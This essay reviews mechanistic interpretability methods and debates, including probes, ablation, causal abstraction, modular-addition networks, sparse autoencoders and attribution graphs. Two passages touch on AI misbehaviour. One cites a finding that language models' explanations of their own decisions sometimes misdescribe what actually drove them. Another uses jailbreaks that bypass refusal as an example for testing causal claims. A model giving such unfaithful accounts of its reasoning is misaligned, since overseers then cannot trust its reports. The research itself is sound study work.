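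Most people would prefer the first explanation because it is simpler, giving each quantity its own unit. But it doesn't match the network any more closely, and in large networks the quantities of interest often don't have their own units. Hu and colleagues note a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features. The activations could also be divided into features in other ways, so the evidence doesn't single out the autoencoder's features as mechanisms.

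A realist might answer that the explanation using income and savings and the one using total and gap are the same explanation in two notations, like a distance in miles and in kilometres. That is reasonable in this example, but to defend uniqueness in general, Ayonrinde and Jaburi would need a rule for when two explanations count as the same, and they don't give one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that every network has a "straightforward explanation" of each output, which is the full record of the calculation. In the loan example, this is the long list of multiplications. The record is also a formal proof that this input gives this output. It is unique, but that doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm describes the calculation.

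They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. A researcher who plans a crude intervention needs less detail than one who has to guarantee that a system is safe, and people differ in the concepts they already have. This is compatible with uniqueness, since maps at different scales can show the same coastline. But the explanation a researcher publishes will reflect choices that the network doesn't determine.

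### What do the activations stand for?

An explanation in terms of income and savings also claims that patterns of activations in the network represent income and savings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent. If a researcher copies it into the processing of an input that lacks the property, the network should become more likely to treat that input as having the property.

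These conditions rule out accidental correlations that the network ignores, but several meanings can still satisfy them. Suppose the red octagons in a set of training photographs are exactly the stop signs. A unit that responds to them carries the same information about both properties. Whether we say it represents red octagons or stop signs, removing its output does the same damage, and copying its activation into the network as it processes a picture of a tree produces the same mistake.

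A photograph of a red octagonal tray might distinguish these two readings. But Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, suggest that a stop-sign detector may instead respond to some complicated relation among pixel values, which they call S and which humans may be unable to grasp. S and stop signs occur together in the training photographs, but elsewhere one can occur without the other. Small changes to an image, some invisible to people, can make a network miss a stop sign.

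The philosophers of language Cappelen and Dever hold that what a system's states mean depends on things outside it, such as its training history and its use. A thought experiment shows why this matters for realists. Suppose a film company builds a network that happens to have the same weights as the bank's, and a viewer's history happens to produce the same input numbers as a loan application. Every activation is then identical, so comparing activations could not reveal that a value of 0.8 in some unit may stand for debt in the bank's network and for a liking for comedies in the film company's.

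Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept much of this, because they also say that a representation must correspond to something in the world. They rely on the "no miracles" argument for that correspondence, but the argument suggests only that some rough correspondence exists, without showing which words describe it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) further points out that reliable predictions and a correct explanation of the network don't together reveal causes in the world. For example, a faithful explanation might show that a network forecasts storms from barometer readings, even though barometers don't cause storms.

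A realist can accept that meaning does not lie wholly inside the network and still hold that the operations do. On this view, the bank and the film company would be running the same mechanism under different labels.

### Real, but beyond human understanding

The mechanism might exist and still be too strange or too large for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a network depends on it and people could never understand it. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, such concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit both forms to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave for others to define.

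They distinguish two reasons for optimism. The first is that people and networks might come to learn the same concepts as networks improve. The second, which is enough on its own, is that people might be able to learn a network's concepts from a good explanation, even concepts they would never have formed on their own.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle, although they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed without at least the weak form. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* objects that the idea that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people can grasp is only an assumption. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives a reason for doubt: human theories are compressed enough to fit in people's heads, but an AI model can hold far more, so its internal models need not be compressed as much.

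Kästner and Crook are more hopeful because they see little reason to think that networks contain structure too alien for people to grasp, and because scientists often invent the concepts they lack. For instance, the OpenAI team borrowed the idea of a "motif" from systems biology to describe recurring patterns of connection in InceptionV1. But people already had the concept of a curve, so success with curve detectors is weak evidence about concepts people have yet to form.

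Even a highly compressible network may not compress into something a person can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an explanation's length should grow more slowly than the network's number of parameters. GPT-3, an older language model, has 175 billion parameters. If the length grew with the square root of that number, an explanation might take about 420,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel. If it grew with the number divided by its base-2 logarithm, which also meets the condition, the explanation would take about 4.7 billion characters, too many for anyone to read.

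Realism could still be true if optimism is false, but people would then have to accept a less faithful explanation to get one they could use.

### People explain each other without studying brains

Cappelen and Dever also question whether explanations need the mechanism. They tell the story of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and lets her watch the calculation. Lucie points to a neuron whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her, but the bank cannot tell her.

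They argue that people have always managed to explain and justify their own and others' decisions without knowing anything about the computations in the brain, so explanation does not require knowledge of internal computation. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to go further and call such knowledge irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, researchers who study a network's internal structure to make AI explainable are bound to fail. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that people explaining an answer have no more access to the mechanism in their brains than a language model has to its own computation, and that the model's justifications can still be correct in the sense that they fit the subject matter.

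They are right that such knowledge is often unnecessary, but that doesn't make it irrelevant. People usually explain a driver's swerve by what she saw on the road, but if she had a seizure, the explanation is in her brain. Similarly, CLIP's neurons helped explain why it mistook an apple for a phone.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks, because people have similar bodies, senses and upbringings, which give each some idea of how another will act in a new situation. Cappelen and Dever themselves stress how much AI systems differ from people in their construction, abilities and history, and call them more alien than the aliens of science fiction.

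Suppose Lucie missed several credit card payments, but the network refused her a mortgage because of where she lives. The missed payments may be a good reason to refuse her, and they fit everything the bank knows about lending, but they are not why the network refused her. Cappelen and Dever distinguish reasons that would justify a decision from reasons that produced it, and they leave open which kind explainable AI should provide. Lucie may need only a short statement of reasons, but an auditor who wants to know whether that statement is true has to find out what the network did.

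*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that language models' explanations of their decisions are often plausible but sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors that determined those decisions. Some of the evidence comes from methods that examine the models' internals.

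## How is a claim about an internal mechanism tested?

Suppose a network always correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, each between 0 and 9. One hypothesis is that it adds a and b first, stores the result S = a + b, and then adds c. Its outputs can't confirm this, because a network that added b and c first would give the same outputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a way of testing such hypotheses inside the network. Researchers also have simpler tests, which support weaker claims.

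### Reading a value out

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To look for S, the researcher records the activations of a group of units, L, for many inputs and fits a linear formula that predicts a + b from those activations. If the formula also works for new inputs, information about a + b is present in L.

A probe may be able to read a + b from L even if the network hasn't added a and b. Suppose one unit in L holds a and another holds b. For the input (1, 2, 3), they hold 1 and 2, and a probe that gives each unit a weight of 1 outputs 3, so the probe does the addition. Even if some unit holds 3, later layers may not use it. Geiger and colleagues constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that the network doesn't use to produce its output.

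Barez and colleagues date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued the information in networks' activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Hu and colleagues warn against assuming that a network uses such information. Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. They can decode the category of the object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise it. Similarly, language models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

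### Removing a part, or moving its value

Ablation tests whether a part matters. The researcher sets the part's activations to zero, or to their average, and observes how the output changes. If L holds S, setting L to zero turns 3 + 3 into 0 + 3, and the network outputs 3 instead of 6. This result shows that the output depends on L, but not that L holds S, because a network that keeps a and b in separate units of L would also output 3. Ablation is evidence of what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, which means that changing a part changes the behaviour. They distinguish this from causal role, which is what the part does.

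Ablating a component isn't always a good test of how much it contributes. When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components can partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. This self-repair can make an important head look unimportant. Hu and colleagues find the opposite error in research on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song at once, but permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. In both cases, the experiment measures the combined effect of losing the part and of how the rest of the system responds.

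In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if copying an activation from a prompt about Italy into a prompt about France changes the stated capital from Paris to Rome, the activation carries information about the country. The result can depend on which second input the researcher chooses and how they score the output.

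### Interchange interventions

In an interchange intervention, the researcher works out the expected result of a patch before running it. They write the hypothesis as a small program, called a causal model, and match each of its variables to a location in the network. Then they make the same swap in the program and the network and compare the outputs.

In the adding example, let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, the researcher replaces the base's S, which is 3, with the source's S, which is 9. Adding the base's third number then gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies the activations of L from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right and the network stores S in L, the output will be 12, although the two inputs add up to 6 and 15.

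An output of 6 would mean that L makes no difference, and 15 would mean that L carries all three numbers. An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored b + c in L would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. A different source input, (4, 7, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What later layers get from L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
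| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a and b | 12 | 14 |
| a and c | 12 | 15 |
| b and c | 12 | 17 |
| a, b and c | 15 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the causal model to agree for every pair of base and source inputs. With 1,000 possible inputs, there are a million pairs. If the outputs always agree, and a similar test succeeds for the location that holds c, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that each variable in the model corresponds to a group of units in the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the units.

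Most hypotheses about real networks fit only partly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output) ÷ (all swaps tested)

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out. When the inputs differ, the measure can detect a mismatch that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right answer, and so matches the causal model's output, for all four of its possible inputs. The causal model has two intermediate variables, and each can be swapped between 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the causal model's on six of them, so their internal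 steps do not fully match, and the accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

Even a perfect score would not show that the adding network had already computed a + b by the time it reached L. If L held 4 and 5 in separate units, copying both would still give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To check for this, the researcher can try to copy a alone. If copying some part of L changes the output to 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, L still holds the two numbers separately.

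Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Networks often spread a quantity over many units, so the researchers used optimisation to find, in each layer, a set of directions in the activations that behaved like the variable they wanted. Up to layer 4, they could move each number separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no partial sum fitted well, so the hypothesis that the network first stores the sum of the first two numbers was only partly right. That sum did fit better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while it is processing the second.

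The hypothesis that a layer holds the total scored 100 per cent in every layer, even those where the network had not yet added any of the numbers. A swap that moves all three numbers always produces the source's answer, so this prediction was almost certain to succeed. More generally, Pîslar and colleagues point out that a causal model with no intermediate variables is trivially faithful, while a structured model tends to become less accurate as researchers try to explain more inputs with it. They suggest combining several causal models and applying each to the inputs it fits. A flexible enough search can also fit more than one causal model to the same network.

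### The modular-addition network

The best-studied attempt to recover a whole algorithm concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 is 7, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network quickly memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking".

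Nanda and colleagues proposed that the trained network performs three steps:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes (cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa)), where wₖ = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb).
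3. For every candidate answer c, it computes cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) and adds up the results for the five frequencies. The candidate with the highest total is the output.

For 100 + 20 and the candidate answer 7, a + b − c is 113, which is a whole number of turns at every frequency, so all five cosines equal 1. If the frequencies are weighted equally, the total is 5. For the candidate 8, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which total about −2. A single frequency would separate some candidates poorly, but a wrong answer is unlikely to have a high cosine at all five.

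Part of the evidence came from inspecting the network's weights and activations. The weights that encode the input numbers were concentrated at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of the neuron's variation. The neurons' activations along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, closely matched the values that step 2 predicts.

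When Nanda and colleagues then intervened by removing any key frequency from the outputs, the loss, a measure of error, rose sharply. Keeping only the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions halved it, and removing only those directions made the network do worse than random guessing. They also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with values from their formulas, which raised the loss by just 3 per cent.

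The explanation also led to a discovery about training. Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies at different stages of training to measure how much the network relied on them. The reliance grew steadily from about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers. This supports the explanation, because nobody had designed it to fit the timing.

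### How later work changed the account

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and reported that similar networks use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards the 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards the 8, on the same line through the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 o'clock, so the line is enough to identify the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, whose midpoint is the centre, and gives a weak signal for nearly opposite numbers. Confidence should therefore depend on the distance between a and b in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. In a network with attention held constant, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the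 outputs, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. The supposed Clock network's activations also depended on the distance between a and b. After statistically comparing hundreds of networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

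McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) revise the middle of Nanda and colleagues' account and leave its beginning and end largely intact. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they found that a first-layer neuron receives the sum of a wave that depends on a and a wave that depends on b, not their product. Products can arise afterwards, in the neuron's non-linear step. For example, squaring x + y gives x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. So a formula made of products could fit the neurons' outputs well even though the network never multiplied the two waves directly.

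McCracken and colleagues place the Clock and the Pizza under one more abstract algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the network, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer to a set of candidates, and the sets overlap at the right answer. Hu and colleagues also recommend this approach of looking for what stays the same across networks and, if necessary, changing the level of the explanation. The choice of unit also mattered. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared whole groups of neurons with the same frequency rather than single neurons. Hu and colleagues similarly cite research on the prefrontal cortex, where scientists could still decode the details of a task after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to those details.

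He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that earlier studies did not fully explain how single-frequency neurons together produce a reliable answer, although Nanda and colleagues had described their network as fully reverse-engineered. He, Wang and colleagues show that in two-layer networks each neuron's signal is noisy, but the neurons of one frequency have evenly spread phases (starting points of their waves), so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. They also prove that a neuron's frequency depends on its random starting weights.

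Attempts to extend the account to other operations had mixed results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalised it to other mathematical groups, including the reordering of lists, but McCracken and colleagues report that a later study of networks trained under the same conditions found a different mechanism for reordering. Earlier researchers had found that networks used nearly all frequencies for modular multiplication, which made their algorithm seem much less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to the use of the standard Fourier transform, which suits addition. With a version designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out.

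The network reduces multiplication to addition with a kind of logarithm. On a clock with seven positions, for example, 2 is 3² (9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7) and 6 is 3³ (27 leaves a remainder of 6). To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 5, as does 12. Hu and colleagues state that every finding depends on the method of measurement before they present their five principles, because this dependence affects all five.

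### A circle that the calculation doesn't use

Language models represent months and weekdays in circles, so they could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving round the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, does this. They found that it mostly uses the same machinery as for ordinary sums instead. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

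Using probes, Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the word for the month, but not at the place in layer 18 where the model combines the month with the number. They located that place with interchange interventions. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, they could move the month or the number alone, with the predicted effect in over 95 per cent of cases. Just after the block, the accuracy for the month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the model had begun to merge the two.

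To show that the merged value was a sum, the researchers tested a more specific prediction. If the model computes 14 on the way to February, copying its state from the August question into an unrelated sum should make it answer 14. It answered 14 or, oddly, 114 in over 60 per cent of such tests, and never answered with a month. The same swap often showed that the model had computed the right sum even when its original answer was wrong. For "twenty months after October", it failed to name the month but had frequently computed 30. The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in that MLP block. But when they tried to change the sum by adjusting only the wave-like features that represent it, they had to make the adjustment ten times its natural strength. They take this as a sign that those features alone may not fully control the later steps.

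A researcher who knows what each part does may still not know how the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues treat as a separate question. They illustrate it with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, a motor area in each half of the brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When scientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Scientists needed both results to conclude that either side can keep the plan going and restore it in the other. Researchers can likewise remove (ablate) parts of a neural network, singly and together, to find out which ones can replace each other.

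### Which claims does each kind of evidence support?

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these kinds of evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, a language model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests, which users sometimes bypass with prompts called jailbreaks.

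| Rung | Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it will work against new jailbreaks |
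| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, a certain change would have led to refusal | The change would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

Probes belong on the first rung, and most ablation and patching on the second. Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful patch shows that a part is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that it is necessary, since other parts might produce the same change. They endorse the recommendation to test both directions, by restoring a part in a disrupted run and by disrupting it in a normal one. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they ablated the key frequencies and then, separately, everything else. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activations that makes refusal more likely. This doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for refusal, because the direction may mix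 several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed. The difficulty is deciding what else to hold fixed. For example, whether an attention head was necessary for an answer may depend on whether later heads are free to compensate for its loss. Joshi and colleagues require a model that specifies what is held fixed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test. To say what the network would have done if it had not represented a request as harmful, a researcher must first know which activations carry that representation.

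In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. In typical cases, a paper used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe activation patching results. The study ranked claims by their verbs, but many researchers probably intend a weaker sense of verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch between wording and evidence to the field's undeveloped terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

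## Are features found in the network or made by the tool?

Before researchers can test a hypothesis about a network's mechanism, they have to decide which parts of the network it is about. In a small network, these can be single neurons. Nanda and colleagues could examine all 512 in their modular-addition network. In larger networks, Anthropic (2023) found neurons unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore stopped using single neurons and looked for features in directions that run across many neurons. They can't identify these directions by inspecting the network, so they train a second model to find them, and what they find depends partly on how they set that model up.

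### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can store three topics:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 |
| Roofs | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Aviation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

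To check for a topic, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that topic's row and adds the results. A text about salt scores 1 for salt and −0.5 for each of the others, and a threshold at zero removes the negative scores. A text about salt and roofs produces activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so both score only 0.5. If all three topics appear, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works only if the topics rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons hard to interpret, since neuron 1 goes up for salt and down for roofs and aviation.

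### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations by way of a list of numbers that are mostly zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write its two steps as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations. The encoder turns it into the sparse code z, which has one number for each feature, and σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

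loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. In the simplest version, the penalty is the sum of the numbers in the code, and with a larger α the autoencoder uses fewer features and reconstructs the input less accurately. Instead of using a penalty, another version, TopK, keeps only the k largest numbers in the code.

The penalty can favour features that the network doesn't have. Suppose a network stores "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a blue square produces (1, 1). An autoencoder with those two features reconstructs this perfectly with a code of 1 and 1, and the penalty is 2. An autoencoder with a single "blue square" feature, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a code of 1.41, and the penalty is only 1.41. Training would favour the compound feature, although by assumption the network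 stores colour and shape separately.

### What the researcher chooses

A dictionary (the autoencoder's full set of features) must be large to hold a compound feature for every combination. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that Anthropic's 2023 study focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features and that a later study used up to 34 million, far more than there are words in English. As dictionaries grow, broad features split into narrower ones. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers have no principled way to choose between the coarser and finer sets.

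Leask and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes. Grindrod reports that the smaller ones lacked features that would have improved their reconstructions, and that features of the larger ones could be broken down into features of the smaller ones, and so were not basic. Leask and colleagues concluded that autoencoders don't find a privileged set of features. Grindrod considers their argument somewhat preliminary because it rests on the behaviour of only two autoencoders.

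The sparsity penalty can also distort general features. If an autoencoder has one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily", both should be active whenever "Lily" occurs. The autoencoder can activate just one by learning "women's names except Lily" in place of the general feature, which researchers call feature absorption. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, counteracts this by requiring some groups of features to reconstruct the activations without the rest.

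Each feature also needs a label, which a language model usually writes after examining the texts that activate the feature most. Grindrod looked up the features active at "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". The automatic label for one of them was about physical effort, which doesn't fit the sentence. The feature's strongest examples were phrases such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", which suggest a feature for verbs about parts of the body. Joshi and colleagues accept that a good label predicts when a feature will be active, but stress that this doesn't confirm what the feature does in the network.

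### Ninety-six runs on the same activations

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed, which determines an autoencoder's starting weights. They trained 96 autoencoders, identical except for the seed, on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They then looked for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. Two features counted as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions would rarely meet this threshold, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions they are almost always close to perpendicular.

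On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few features were close to the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Deleting stable features did much more damage to the reconstructions and to GPT-2's predictions than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The ratio was meant to allow for how rarely unstable features are active. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 per cent of the descriptions of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases and meanings.

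The unstable features changed direction from run to run, but the subspace they spanned (everything that can be reached by combining them) stayed much the same, so they were not simply noise. Similarly, in the bank's network, income and savings are one pair of axes, total and gap are another, and both pairs cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues also made artificial data from features they had chosen, some of which were confined to a small subspace. The autoencoders recovered this subspace but not the individual features in it.

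The artificial data had a correct answer, and the autoencoders didn't find it, so disagreement between runs doesn't prove that a network has no features of its own. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that the features come from the network, because all 96 autoencoders had the same size and loss, so a bias towards compounds like "blue square" could appear in every run. The recurring subspace is better evidence of something in the network, but it doesn't identify individual concepts.

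### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the features, even though the transformers had learned nothing. This is similar to Adebayo and colleagues' finding that the output of an edge detector resembled some saliency maps.

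One likely reason is that even an untrained transformer turns each word into its own list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "salt". Such a feature reflects a real pattern in the text but no learned computation. Some features of a trained network may still reflect learned computation, but a sensible label isn't enough to show that they do. Researchers should also run the same analysis on an untrained copy and look for features that the copy lacks.

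### Tracing a more readable copy

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic (2025) first finds features and then looks for the circuits that connect them. The result for a single prompt is an attribution graph. Grindrod gives the example of a model completing "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is". In the graph, features for capitals and states become active, followed by a feature for Texas that raises the probability of "Austin".

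The researchers trace a replacement model rather than the original. In it, a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. The transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, takes the blocks' input and approximates their output using a sparse set of features. For the prompt being studied, the researchers hold the attention patterns at their original values and add an error term to correct the transcoder's mistakes. One feature's direct contribution to another is then simple to calculate. If the Texas feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to "Austin" has a strength of 1.5, it contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3.

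| Part of the explanation | How researchers make it | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Features | By training the transcoder | Change the original model's activations along a feature's direction |
| Labels and groups | By reading examples | See whether a label predicts when the feature is active |
| Connections | By calculating them in the replacement model | Change one feature in the original and see whether the next one changes |
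| Error term | By adding whatever is missing | No check, because it stands for the unexplained part |

The error term ensures that the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so a correct answer is not evidence for the graph. The evidence comes from interventions on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When they replaced its Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later replicated and extended the method.

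The Sacramento result is hard to explain unless the model uses something like the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital. It is weaker evidence that the model treats the Texas feature as a single unit, because changing a network along the compound direction "blue square" would have a predictable effect even if the network stored "blue" and "square" separately. Interventions can also take a model outside its normal range. Grindrod notes that steering a model towards a feature usually needs activations higher than the feature would normally reach. In one demonstration, researchers pushed Claude towards its Golden Gate Bridge feature until it claimed to be the bridge.

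### The return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread it. He claims that most neurons can be understood without a second model to untangle them. In the new reading, described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the cat-and-car neuron may simply detect pointed things, because it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to at least 99 per cent.

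Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" (the positive and negative signs of each neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, have one main job. Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The two figures come from different models and standards, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating them as a like-for-like improvement. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

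These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as one job with offshoots and admits that the 90 per cent figure changes with the thresholds. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose.

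A companion study relies less on anyone's judgement of what belongs together. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model, then tested whether the descriptions predicted what activated those neurons. Using a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or parts of words). Still, Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

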